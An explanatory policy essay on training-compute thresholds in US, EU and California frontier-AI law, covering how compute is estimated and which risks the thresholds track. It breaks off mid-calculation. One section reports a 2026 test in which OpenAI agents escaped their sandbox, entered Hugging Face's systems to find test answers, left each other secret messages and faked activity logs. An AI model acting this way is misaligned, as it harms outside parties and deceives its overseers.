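# Which risks training-compute thresholds in frontier AI law were meant to track

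## Training compute and the three purposes a threshold can serve

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used it to decide which models and companies fall under special rules. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption begins. The European Union uses 10^25 operations. The US federal government used 10^26 for a little over a year, and California uses 10^26 now. The rules concern the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, which lawmakers usually call "frontier" models.

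A compute threshold always stands in for some other concern, because computation itself harms nobody. Lawmakers have mentioned several concerns: people might use a powerful model to build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, a model might act outside the control of the company that made it, or officials might not know who is training which models, and where. Most of the laws mention more than one of these, and it is impossible to tell from the number alone which concern led to it.

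### What the number counts

An operation is one basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which are stored as a string of digits and an exponent that places the point, as in scientific notation. One calculation on them is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's order on AI, also defines integer operations, which involve only whole numbers. Its threshold covers both kinds, so a developer could not have avoided the threshold by changing number formats.

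Training compute is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with computing speed, the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. The executive order used both measures, with a separate threshold for computing clusters (large groups of linked chips) that could perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half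 days to perform 10^26 operations.

For most language models there is a shortcut that requires no chip records. It needs two facts: the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backward from the error to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

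Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. According to its Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reports the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little under two-fifths of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

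Since the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, a small model can use more training compute than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two examples. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22.

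The shortcut applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the active parameters. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds, whereas counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both.

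A developer can instead estimate training compute from its own records of hardware use. The Commission's method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 at half of peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

Deciding which compute to count is as much a legal choice as a technical one. Under the EU guidelines, a company should add up all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and generating private synthetic data. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. California's current law also counts fine-tuning and other material changes. Heim and Koessler would count only the main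 training run, because the known statistical relations between compute and performance are based on that run and because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. The largest share they knew of in 2024 was 14 percent. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold, but it could move a model that is close to one.

### The laws and their present status

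Three instruments matter most here, if California's two bills count as one effort:

- October 2023: Executive Order 14110, United States. President Biden signed it on 30 October. It made 10^26 operations a provisional trigger for reports to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.
- June 2024: the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them dates from 2 August 2026.
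- September 2024: SB 1047, California. The state legislature passed this bill by Senator Scott Wiener, which also relied on a compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so it never became law.
- September 2025: SB 53, California. Newsom signed this narrower bill, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

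The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the presumption at 10^25. It also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) noted in November that SB 53 remains California's operative frontier law, although a federal litigation task force has California's AI laws among its targets. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats California's choices about how to implement SB 53 as still open and as having consequences well beyond the state. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definition of "frontier model"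 needs updating, which bears directly on the threshold.

### Trigger, proxy and target

Ordinary discussion of these laws mixes up three ideas. The trigger is the measurable fact that brings a legal duty into force. The target is the danger, or the lack of information, that the duty is meant to address. A proxy is an easily measured quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure.

The EU AI Act's trigger is cumulative training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a sign of systemic risk, which is the target. Two of the Act's procedures fit this reading. A company whose model crosses the threshold can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Neither procedure would make sense if the European legislators had thought large computations dangerous in themselves. The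 Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities when explaining a lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Lawmakers accept compute as an imperfect proxy because a company can estimate it before training starts. The company cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until release. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter, then testing the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. The Institute for Law & AI's article similarly treats the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

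If officials want visibility into who is training the largest models, training compute measures almost exactly what they want to know. Using it to track the risk of biological weapons requires them to assume that more compute makes a model more capable in general, and that a more capable model gives more help to someone building a weapon. A threshold can therefore be well designed for visibility but doubtful as a way to detect any particular danger.

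The same threshold can target different risks. The executive order used 10^26 both in its rule on reports from American developers and in a planned rule that would have cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The second rule was explicitly about "malicious cyber-enabled activity", a much narrower concern than the first rule's.

Some triggers are unrelated to danger. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although revenue doesn't indicate whether a model can help with a weapon. According to the legislature's findings, the purpose was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

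### Misuse, loss of control and government visibility

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a model. These laws mention biological and cyber misuse most often, and the two require different evidence because a model that is good at finding software flaws may not be good at virology. Loss of control is harm caused by a model acting outside the control of its developer or user. Heim and Koessler similarly distinguish models that people misuse from models that pursue "misaligned objectives", meaning goals their developers did not intend.

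Government visibility means officials know who is training which models, where, and with what test results. Unlike preventing misuse or loss of control, it addresses a lack of information rather than a harm. Officials may want this information to prevent either of those risks. But visibility is a purpose of its own when they want the information before deciding which risk deserves their attention.

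The definitions need to handle the hard case of an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself over many steps) that receives a legitimate task and breaks into another company's network to complete it. Something close to this happened in July 2026, during an internal test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI ran the test in a closed computing environment and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models got out onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models had instructions to hack, but no instructions to break into another company's servers.

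By the definitions above, this was loss of control, because nobody at OpenAI was using the models to attack Hugging Face. If a criminal had given the same agents the same target, the damage would have been identical, but it would have been cyber misuse. The word "cyber" in a statute therefore doesn't distinguish misuse from loss of control, since it describes the harm and not whether a person intended it.

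The incident can count as a loss of control even if OpenAI brought it on itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against the company in November 2026 under unfair-competition and nuisance law, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue machines with scorn. It also refers repeatedly to loss of control and alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 such events during testing. These claims are consistent, because foreseeability bears on the company's fault. A driver who sets off with bad brakes is at fault for the crash that follows, but has still lost control of the car.

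Another doubt is whether the agents were deceptive. Some legal definitions cover only models that escape oversight by deceiving people, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) pointed out in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the agents may just have used every available means to solve the problem. That reading became less plausible when investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The definition used here does not require deception, because a model that openly enters a stranger's network is still outside its developer's control.

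Misuse and loss of control can overlap, for example when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules and has it write attack software. The model is then outside its developer's control but under its user's. It seems best to check first whether a person intended the harm and, if so, to call the case misuse.

The incident also shows that visibility and control are separate purposes. At a hearing in August, an official of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, referring to the severity of the incident rather than to training compute. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death, and the fourth is a narrow one about deceiving the developer. The public learned of the break-in because the two companies disclosed it. A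 stricter reporting rule would have informed the state without necessarily stopping the attack. Better containment might have stopped it without officials learning what the models could do.

### Four tests of what a threshold was for

Four kinds of evidence can link a threshold to a purpose: the dangers the law names, where the number appears in the text, the duties that follow from crossing it, and officials' explanations. Each would differ depending on the purpose.

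| Evidence | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Government visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Help for non-experts in making weapons | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Evading oversight, deceiving the developer | Officials' lack of timely information |
| Place of the number | A separate, probably lower, line for models trained on biological data | In rules about hacking ability or suspicious customers | In rules that begin during training, before any release | In a reporting clause, perhaps beside a line for computing clusters |
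| Duties | Tests of weapons assistance; safeguards against dangerous requests | Tests of hacking ability; limits on who gets access | Containment, monitoring and shutdown, including for models used only inside the company | Reports of plans, locations, ownership and test results |
| Official explanations | Terrorists and laboratories | Criminals and hostile states | Autonomous behaviour that developers cannot stop | The need to know who is building what |

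The risks named in these documents are the easiest evidence to find of what a threshold was meant to track, but also the weakest, because drafters can add a risk to a list without burdening anyone. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a single sentence, then turn to the need to inform the government. The executive order's definition of the models it covered included a similar range of risks. A European Commission web page on the guidelines lists risks to fundamental rights and safety along with loss of control over the model. Such lists can show that a risk was a possible target, but they seldom show which risk the threshold was meant to track. After the Hugging Face incident, any mention of cyberattacks also needs to be reread for who the drafters thought would carry them out.

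Where a threshold appears in a law can be better evidence of its purpose. The executive order set a second threshold, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genetic code. This is a thousandth of the general threshold and is hard to explain except by a concern with biology. The drafters evidently did not think the general threshold of 10^26 sufficient for biological risk, which raises the question of what risks it was meant to track. In SB 53, by contrast, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, on which every later duty depends, so its position reveals little about its purpose.

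The duties a law imposes are better evidence of its purpose because they burden companies, and somebody had to decide that the burden was worthwhile. A visibility rule should require companies to report their plans before training begins and the location of their machines, though neither does much directly to prevent an attack. A rule aimed at loss of control has to cover models that the company uses only internally, because a model can escape before anyone outside has heard of it, as the unreleased one at OpenAI did. A duty that begins at release would come too late. A rule aimed at misuse by outsiders would naturally apply from release, although someone could steal the model before then.

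Some duties fit several targets. Protecting a model's weights (the parameter values that make up the model) keeps them from thieves who want to misuse them and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Mandatory testing is similarly ambiguous, so the subject of the tests matters. Reports on biological weapons and on self-replication both inform officials, but about different dangers.

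The compute threshold alone triggers only some of SB 53's duties. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a developer that meets only this threshold must publish a high-level transparency report with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents. Only developers that also exceed the revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the purpose of every duty in the statute to the 10^26 compute threshold.

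Official explanations need the most care, because their value depends on who was speaking and when. Findings that a legislature adopted along with a law carry more weight than a sponsor's later remarks. The Commission's guidelines show how the body that enforces the Act understands it, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", which is a criticism of the proxy and not of the bill's target. Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026 that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, but he was running for Congress and defending his own bill with two years of hindsight, so the bill's text is better evidence of its purpose.

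When the four kinds of evidence disagree, the duties a law imposes deserve the most weight and its list of dangers deserves the least. If a law's text discusses loss of control at length but the law requires nothing until a model goes on sale, it was in practice aimed at some other risk.

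## The dangers behind “dual-use foundation model” in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for the models that concerned its drafters. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Section 3(k) defines the whole phrase, and its definition is the best guide in the order to the purpose of the 10^26-operation threshold, although it doesn't include a number of operations itself.

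### The definition in section 3(k)

As printed in the Federal Register, the definition has five conditions, and a model must meet all of them:

- It learned from broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the training data, such as the next word, without labels from people.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
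- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

Only the last condition concerns danger. The rest would fit almost any large language model of 2023.

The order gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk. It might greatly lower the barrier that keeps people without expertise from making, obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

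The order introduces these examples with "such as," so the list is illustrative. A model that was very good at manipulating financial markets could qualify as a risk to national economic security, although none of the examples mentions finance. But the drafters could have picked many other examples, so these are presumably the dangers they had most in mind.

The order's list of dangers may be partly borrowed. Three months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had given four examples of dangerous capabilities. The paper had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and think tanks. Three of its examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, and causing catastrophic harm by cyberattack. The fourth was "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation",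 which the order repeats almost word for word. The order leaves out disinformation and adds radiological and nuclear weapons. The resemblance doesn't prove borrowing, but coincidence seems unlikely.

The phrase "permitting the evasion" doesn't specify who does the evading, so it could describe a criminal who uses a model to hide from the police. In a footnote to their version, Anderljung and colleagues explain that they had in mind future AI systems with both the ability and the propensity to deceive their users. They thought it unclear whether models would develop that way but unwise to dismiss the possibility. If the order's drafters meant the same thing, their third example is about loss of control. It covers only loss of control through deception, though, so an agent that openly broke out of a test environment would have to qualify under the cyber example or the general wording about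 security.

Two other features of the definition point toward misuse. A model counts if someone could "easily" modify it to perform dangerous tasks, and it counts even if the developer has added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. This makes sense if the worry is that people will steal a model or strip out its safeguards, a risk the order raises elsewhere when it discusses models with publicly available weights.

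### Danger in the definition, size in the trigger

None of these conditions determined which companies had to report to the government. Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for that purpose. Until it did, an interim trigger covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. The trigger included no condition about dangerous tasks, broad data or parameters.

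The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the order thus had two definitions. One depended on subjective judgments about a model's abilities, and the other was a placeholder training-compute threshold that a company could check against its own records. As the institute reads the placeholder, the reporting duty applied to all general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to none below that threshold.

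The split was practical because the reporting duty extended to planned training runs, which had not yet produced a model to test. Anderljung and colleagues had faced the same problem and defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, whether or not they actually had them. They suggested a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify such models, and expected regulators to refine the category later using other features.

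Two imaginary models show how far apart the definitions could be. Suppose a company trains a general model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

Suppose also that the company's own tests show the model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a biological weapon. The model meets the definition in section 3(k), yet the company doesn't have to report it to the government. The 10^23 threshold doesn't apply, because the training data were mostly ordinary text. Commerce could have covered such a model only by changing the technical conditions.

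Suppose another company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general model after removing virology and hacking material from the data. The model does badly at every dangerous task, and nobody can easily change that. It does not meet the definition in section 3(k), but the company still has to report. The interim trigger covers "any model", so it would be hard to argue that a harmless one is exempt because the reporting clause concerns only "potential dual-use foundation models". The company also could hardly have shown before training that the model would be harmless.

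Including a harmless model means some paperwork for its developer and reassuring test results for the government, whereas missing a dangerous one leaves officials unaware of exactly what section 3(k) describes. If the drafters had chosen the threshold mainly with biological weapons in mind, they would probably have set it low and accepted many unnecessary reports. Instead, they set it so high that almost a year later, by the Commerce Department's estimate in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), it still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

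The definition could cover much smaller models. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about one fifty-fifth of the trigger. The parameter condition wouldn't exclude such a model, though whether it could do anything dangerous is an empirical question. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a definition built on layers of proxies can easily lose its connection to its original purpose, and in the order that gap existed from the start.

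### The test results companies had to report

The danger also appears in the reporting requirements for companies above the trigger. These companies had to give the government information about their training plans and security, along with results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects listed in section 4.2(a)(i)(C).

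All four dangers have close counterparts in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments that several AI companies made that July. The commitments applied to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released, and they set no compute threshold.

| Results to report under the order | Counterpart in the July 2023 commitments | Purpose it mainly serves |
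|---|---|---|
| Lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors | Lowering barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Biological misuse |
| Discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits | Helping to find and exploit vulnerabilities, with a note on defensive uses | Cyber misuse |
| Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | Effects of tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems | Loss of control, and some misuse |
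| Self-replication or propagation | Models making copies of themselves | Loss of control |

The biological item is narrower than the weapons example in section 3(k). It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refers to "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and criminals rather than foreign governments. It is also the best textual evidence that the 10^26 threshold was meant partly to track biological risk, because it required companies training general models above that threshold to tell the government what they had learned about the models' usefulness to bioterrorists.

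The cyber item concerns exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. On its face this is about misuse, but the same test result would also help in judging loss of control, because a model that can find and exploit flaws is better equipped to break out of the environment its developer runs it in.

The July commitments suggest that the item on influencing "real or virtual events" is about models that use tools and can control physical systems, since the corresponding item there covers those models. The order's wording is unclear, and read alone it might seem to be about election interference or propaganda. If the first reading is right, the government wanted to know whether a model could act in the world without a person carrying out each step. That ability matters for loss of control, but it would also help someone who wanted to sabotage a power station.

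Self-replication is the clearest case of loss of control on the list, because a developer can't simply switch off a model that has copied itself to somebody else's computer. It could also involve misuse, since "propagation" describes what a computer worm does too, and a criminal might want a model that spreads like one.

The reporting clause covers models that can act and spread, but its list omits deception, the only form of lost control mentioned in section 3(k)'s definition. The drafters apparently thought of loss of control in at least two ways and didn't reconcile them. They also left out bias and discrimination, which the July commitments had included among the subjects for red-teaming. The order deals with those harms in other sections, unrelated to the threshold.

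The list is weaker evidence of the order's concerns than a testing requirement would be, because companies only had to report the results of any relevant testing they "conducted". A company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it. Companies also had to describe any safety measures they had taken, but the clause didn't require them to fix or contain a dangerous model. When the Commerce Department later explained why it wanted all four kinds of result, it cited the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use the models to threaten national defense. By that account, the department wanted even the self-replication results largely because of concerns about misuse.

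### Whether 10^26 was tuned to biology

The separate line for biological models is the main reason to doubt that biology determined the general threshold. The argument has two premises:

1. The order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general one.
2. The drafters would have had no reason to do this if they had thought 10^26 low enough to catch the models that create biological risk.

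Therefore, they didn't choose 10^26 as the level at which biological risk becomes serious.

Existing biological models support the argument. Biological sequence models learn from strings of DNA, RNA or amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) much as a language model learns from text. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* analyzed nearly a hundred such models and found that the largest, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had used about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the biological threshold but less than one percent of the general one. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold. If the general threshold of 10^26 had been the only one, developers would not have had to report any of these models to the government.

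In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale Launches with ESM3* reports that training it took a trillion teraflops, more than any other known model in biology. That is 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observed that the lower threshold would put biological models under more oversight than general-purpose ones.

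The drafters departed from their own definition to include models trained on biological sequences. A model trained only on protein sequences has hardly learned from "broad data" and isn't obviously applicable across a wide range of contexts, so it would probably fall outside the definition in section 3(k) however dangerous it was. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded such narrow models from their idea of frontier AI because they thought more targeted regulation would suit them better. The order's 10^23 threshold for biological-sequence models is a targeted rule of that kind, included within a general one.

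Premise 2 is open to doubt because biological models were much smaller than language models. xTrimoPGLM-100B was the largest model in its field, yet Epoch AI puts it at roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model released three years earlier. The drafters may have set two thresholds because they wanted one near the largest models in each field. In that case, neither 10^23 nor 10^26 was a measured level of biological danger, and the gap between them reflects the sizes of the models rather than a judgment about weapons.

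One can accept the separate threshold for biology and still argue that the general threshold covers biological risk, because general models can help with weapons by another route. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes language models from "biological design tools", which are trained on biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. Design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because they could let experts make something worse than nature has produced. The main risk from language models is that they could lower the barrier to misuse by giving more people access to existing knowledge.

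Sandbrink gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. One proposed reason is that its lead scientist, a trained virologist, didn't appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot might have corrected that mistake, which a protein design tool would not have done. A language model can also suggest things the user hasn't thought to ask about, and it may help with the small adjustments to laboratory methods that published protocols leave out.

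Section 3(k), which refers to lowering the barrier for non-experts, describes this route in almost the same terms, and so does the biological item on the red-team list. The two thresholds could therefore have covered different risks, with 10^23 for tools that help experts and 10^26 for models that help beginners. The reply shows that biology was one of the targets of the general threshold.

This doesn't show that the drafters chose the number based on biological risk. The order gives no reason to think that a language model becomes seriously useful to a weapon-maker at around 10^26 operations and not at 10^25, and the evidence available in 2023 could not have supplied one. Sandbrink called the risks he described "largely speculative". He cited an exercise in which students without scientific training used language models for an hour and identified four potential pandemic pathogens, but the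 exercise had no comparison group using only the internet.

The two thresholds also left a gap, because the lower one applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Galactica-120B, a scientific language model from 2022, used more than 10^23 operations and learned partly from protein databases, but most of its data was text. Epoch AI concluded that it probably fell outside the rule. It also estimated that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still avoid both thresholds. Such a model might match or exceed smaller specialized models whose developers did have to report them. Sandbrink had raised the possibility that language models fine-tuned on biological data could become the most powerful design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats language models, genome and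 protein models, and automated laboratories together as sources of biological risk.

Much of what the order did about biological weapons didn't depend on compute. Section 4.4 dealt with AI and CBRN threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It directed the Department of Homeland Security to report on which types of AI model might present such threats, and commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that covered models trained on biological data. It also required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. Sandbrink considered screening one of the most effective defenses, since anyone with a dangerous design still has to obtain the physical material. These measures applied regardless of model size, so the order relied less on the general threshold to address biological risks.

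### The same number as a sign of cyber capability

Section 4.2(c) reused 10^26 for another purpose. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities that might serve "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce was to work out which technical conditions indicated such capabilities. Until then, section 4.2(c)(iii) presumed that a model had them if it met two conditions together:

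- it required more than 10^26 operations, and
- it was trained on a cluster in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The cyber presumption required both a large model and a large cluster, and neither condition concerns hacking. A foreign company training a model to translate novels would meet them as easily as one training a model to attack banks. Section 4.2(b), by contrast, required an American company to report either a large model or a large cluster.

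This narrowed the rule in a way that seems unrelated to cyber risk. A customer could rent a cluster with half the specified capacity, run it at 40 percent of its maximum speed, and finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The presumption would not apply even if the run slightly exceeded the threshold. Splitting the work between two data centers might also avoid the presumption, and in either case the model could be as good at hacking as one that triggered it.

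The cluster condition makes more sense as a description of what a cloud company can see, because the rule relied on cloud companies to spot foreign training runs. A cloud company knows how many machines a customer has rented, where they are and how they are connected, but it often won't know what data the customer is using or what the finished model can do.

The reference to malicious cyber activity also had a legal function. Section 4.2(c) begins with the president's finding that further steps were needed to address the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in April 2015. In his letter to Congress, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as the authority, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners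 after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The duty on American developers rested on a different law, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry.

Several details suggest that the drafters named cyber risk because they had legal powers to address it, rather than because it was the danger they saw. The compute threshold is the same as in the general reporting rule, which would be a strange coincidence if the drafters had derived it from hacking ability. The 10^23 threshold for biological models is absent, so a foreign customer could train a large biological model on American machines without triggering a report under the interim test. An emergency about cyberattacks would have been an awkward legal basis for requiring such a report.

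Some readers at the time ignored the cyber label. A U.S. Senate (2024) letter proposing a framework for extreme AI risks described the duty as reporting training runs for "the most advanced frontier models" when foreigners were involved. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, noted that the definition Commerce proposed could capture transactions involving all sufficiently large models.

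The cyber concern predated the AI order. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, and the department asked for public comments that September. Its Bureau of Industry and Security explained the reasons in the resulting proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data, spy and attack critical infrastructure, then moving to new servers before investigators could catch up. The bureau feared that they would now use the same services to train models that could assist or automate their attacks.

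A separate national emergency over weapons of mass destruction, declared in 1994 by Executive Order 12938, was also in force and might have supported a rule about biological models. But the drafters would have had to build that rule from scratch, whereas the cyber emergency already had a program for cloud customers to which they could add AI training.

The legal authority available to Commerce probably explains why the cloud rule named only cyber risk, but that doesn't necessarily mean the concern was a pretext. Commerce took the risk seriously enough to propose a definition that went beyond size. A model would have to meet either the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or other "technical parameters of concern", and it would also need capabilities that could aid cyberattacks, such as finding vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up passwords, or controlling hacked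 machines remotely. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* pointed out that the bureau would have to determine whether a model had such capabilities. The interim presumption required no such determination, and a foreign customer's model counted as a potential hacking tool because of its size and the cluster that trained it.

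## Government visibility as a purpose of the US reporting duty

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters. It did not require licenses or ban any models. If a company's testers found that a new model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, the company had to tell the government, but the section did not stop it from then selling the model.

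Companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model, or had shown an intent to develop one, owed the government three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from intruders
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-teaming, along with any safety measures they had taken.

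The section also required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Nearly all of the reporting duty fits the purpose of government visibility. The hardware requirement is the clearest case, because a computing cluster has no dangerous capabilities of its own, such as expertise in virology or the ability to deceive. Officials could learn from a hardware report only who might be able to train a large model, and where. The required test results are the main reason to doubt that officials only wanted to know who was building what, since the order listed four dangerous subjects for those results.

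### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office best known for export controls, administered the reporting duty. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a permanent system to follow this survey, which the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls a "pilot survey".

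Under the proposed rule, as printed in the Federal Register, a company would have had to email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or developing a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. After receiving a notice, the bureau would send detailed questions about training, weights, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once and had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

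The first step, like the order's interim trigger, involved no judgment about danger. The bureau would ask about dangerous capabilities only after it knew who was training which models. If officials had already settled on one risk, they could have started by asking about it.

The bureau left models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23, to a separate survey, so the permanent quarterly system would have used only the general threshold and the cluster threshold. The follow-up questions still covered tests of whether a general model could help make biological weapons.

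The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, under which all of this information would have been confidential, available to officials but not to the public.

### How the model and cluster thresholds fit together

At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would reach the model threshold in about 11.6 days. Real training runs never reach that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilization, meaning two-fifths of the maximum, the calculation is

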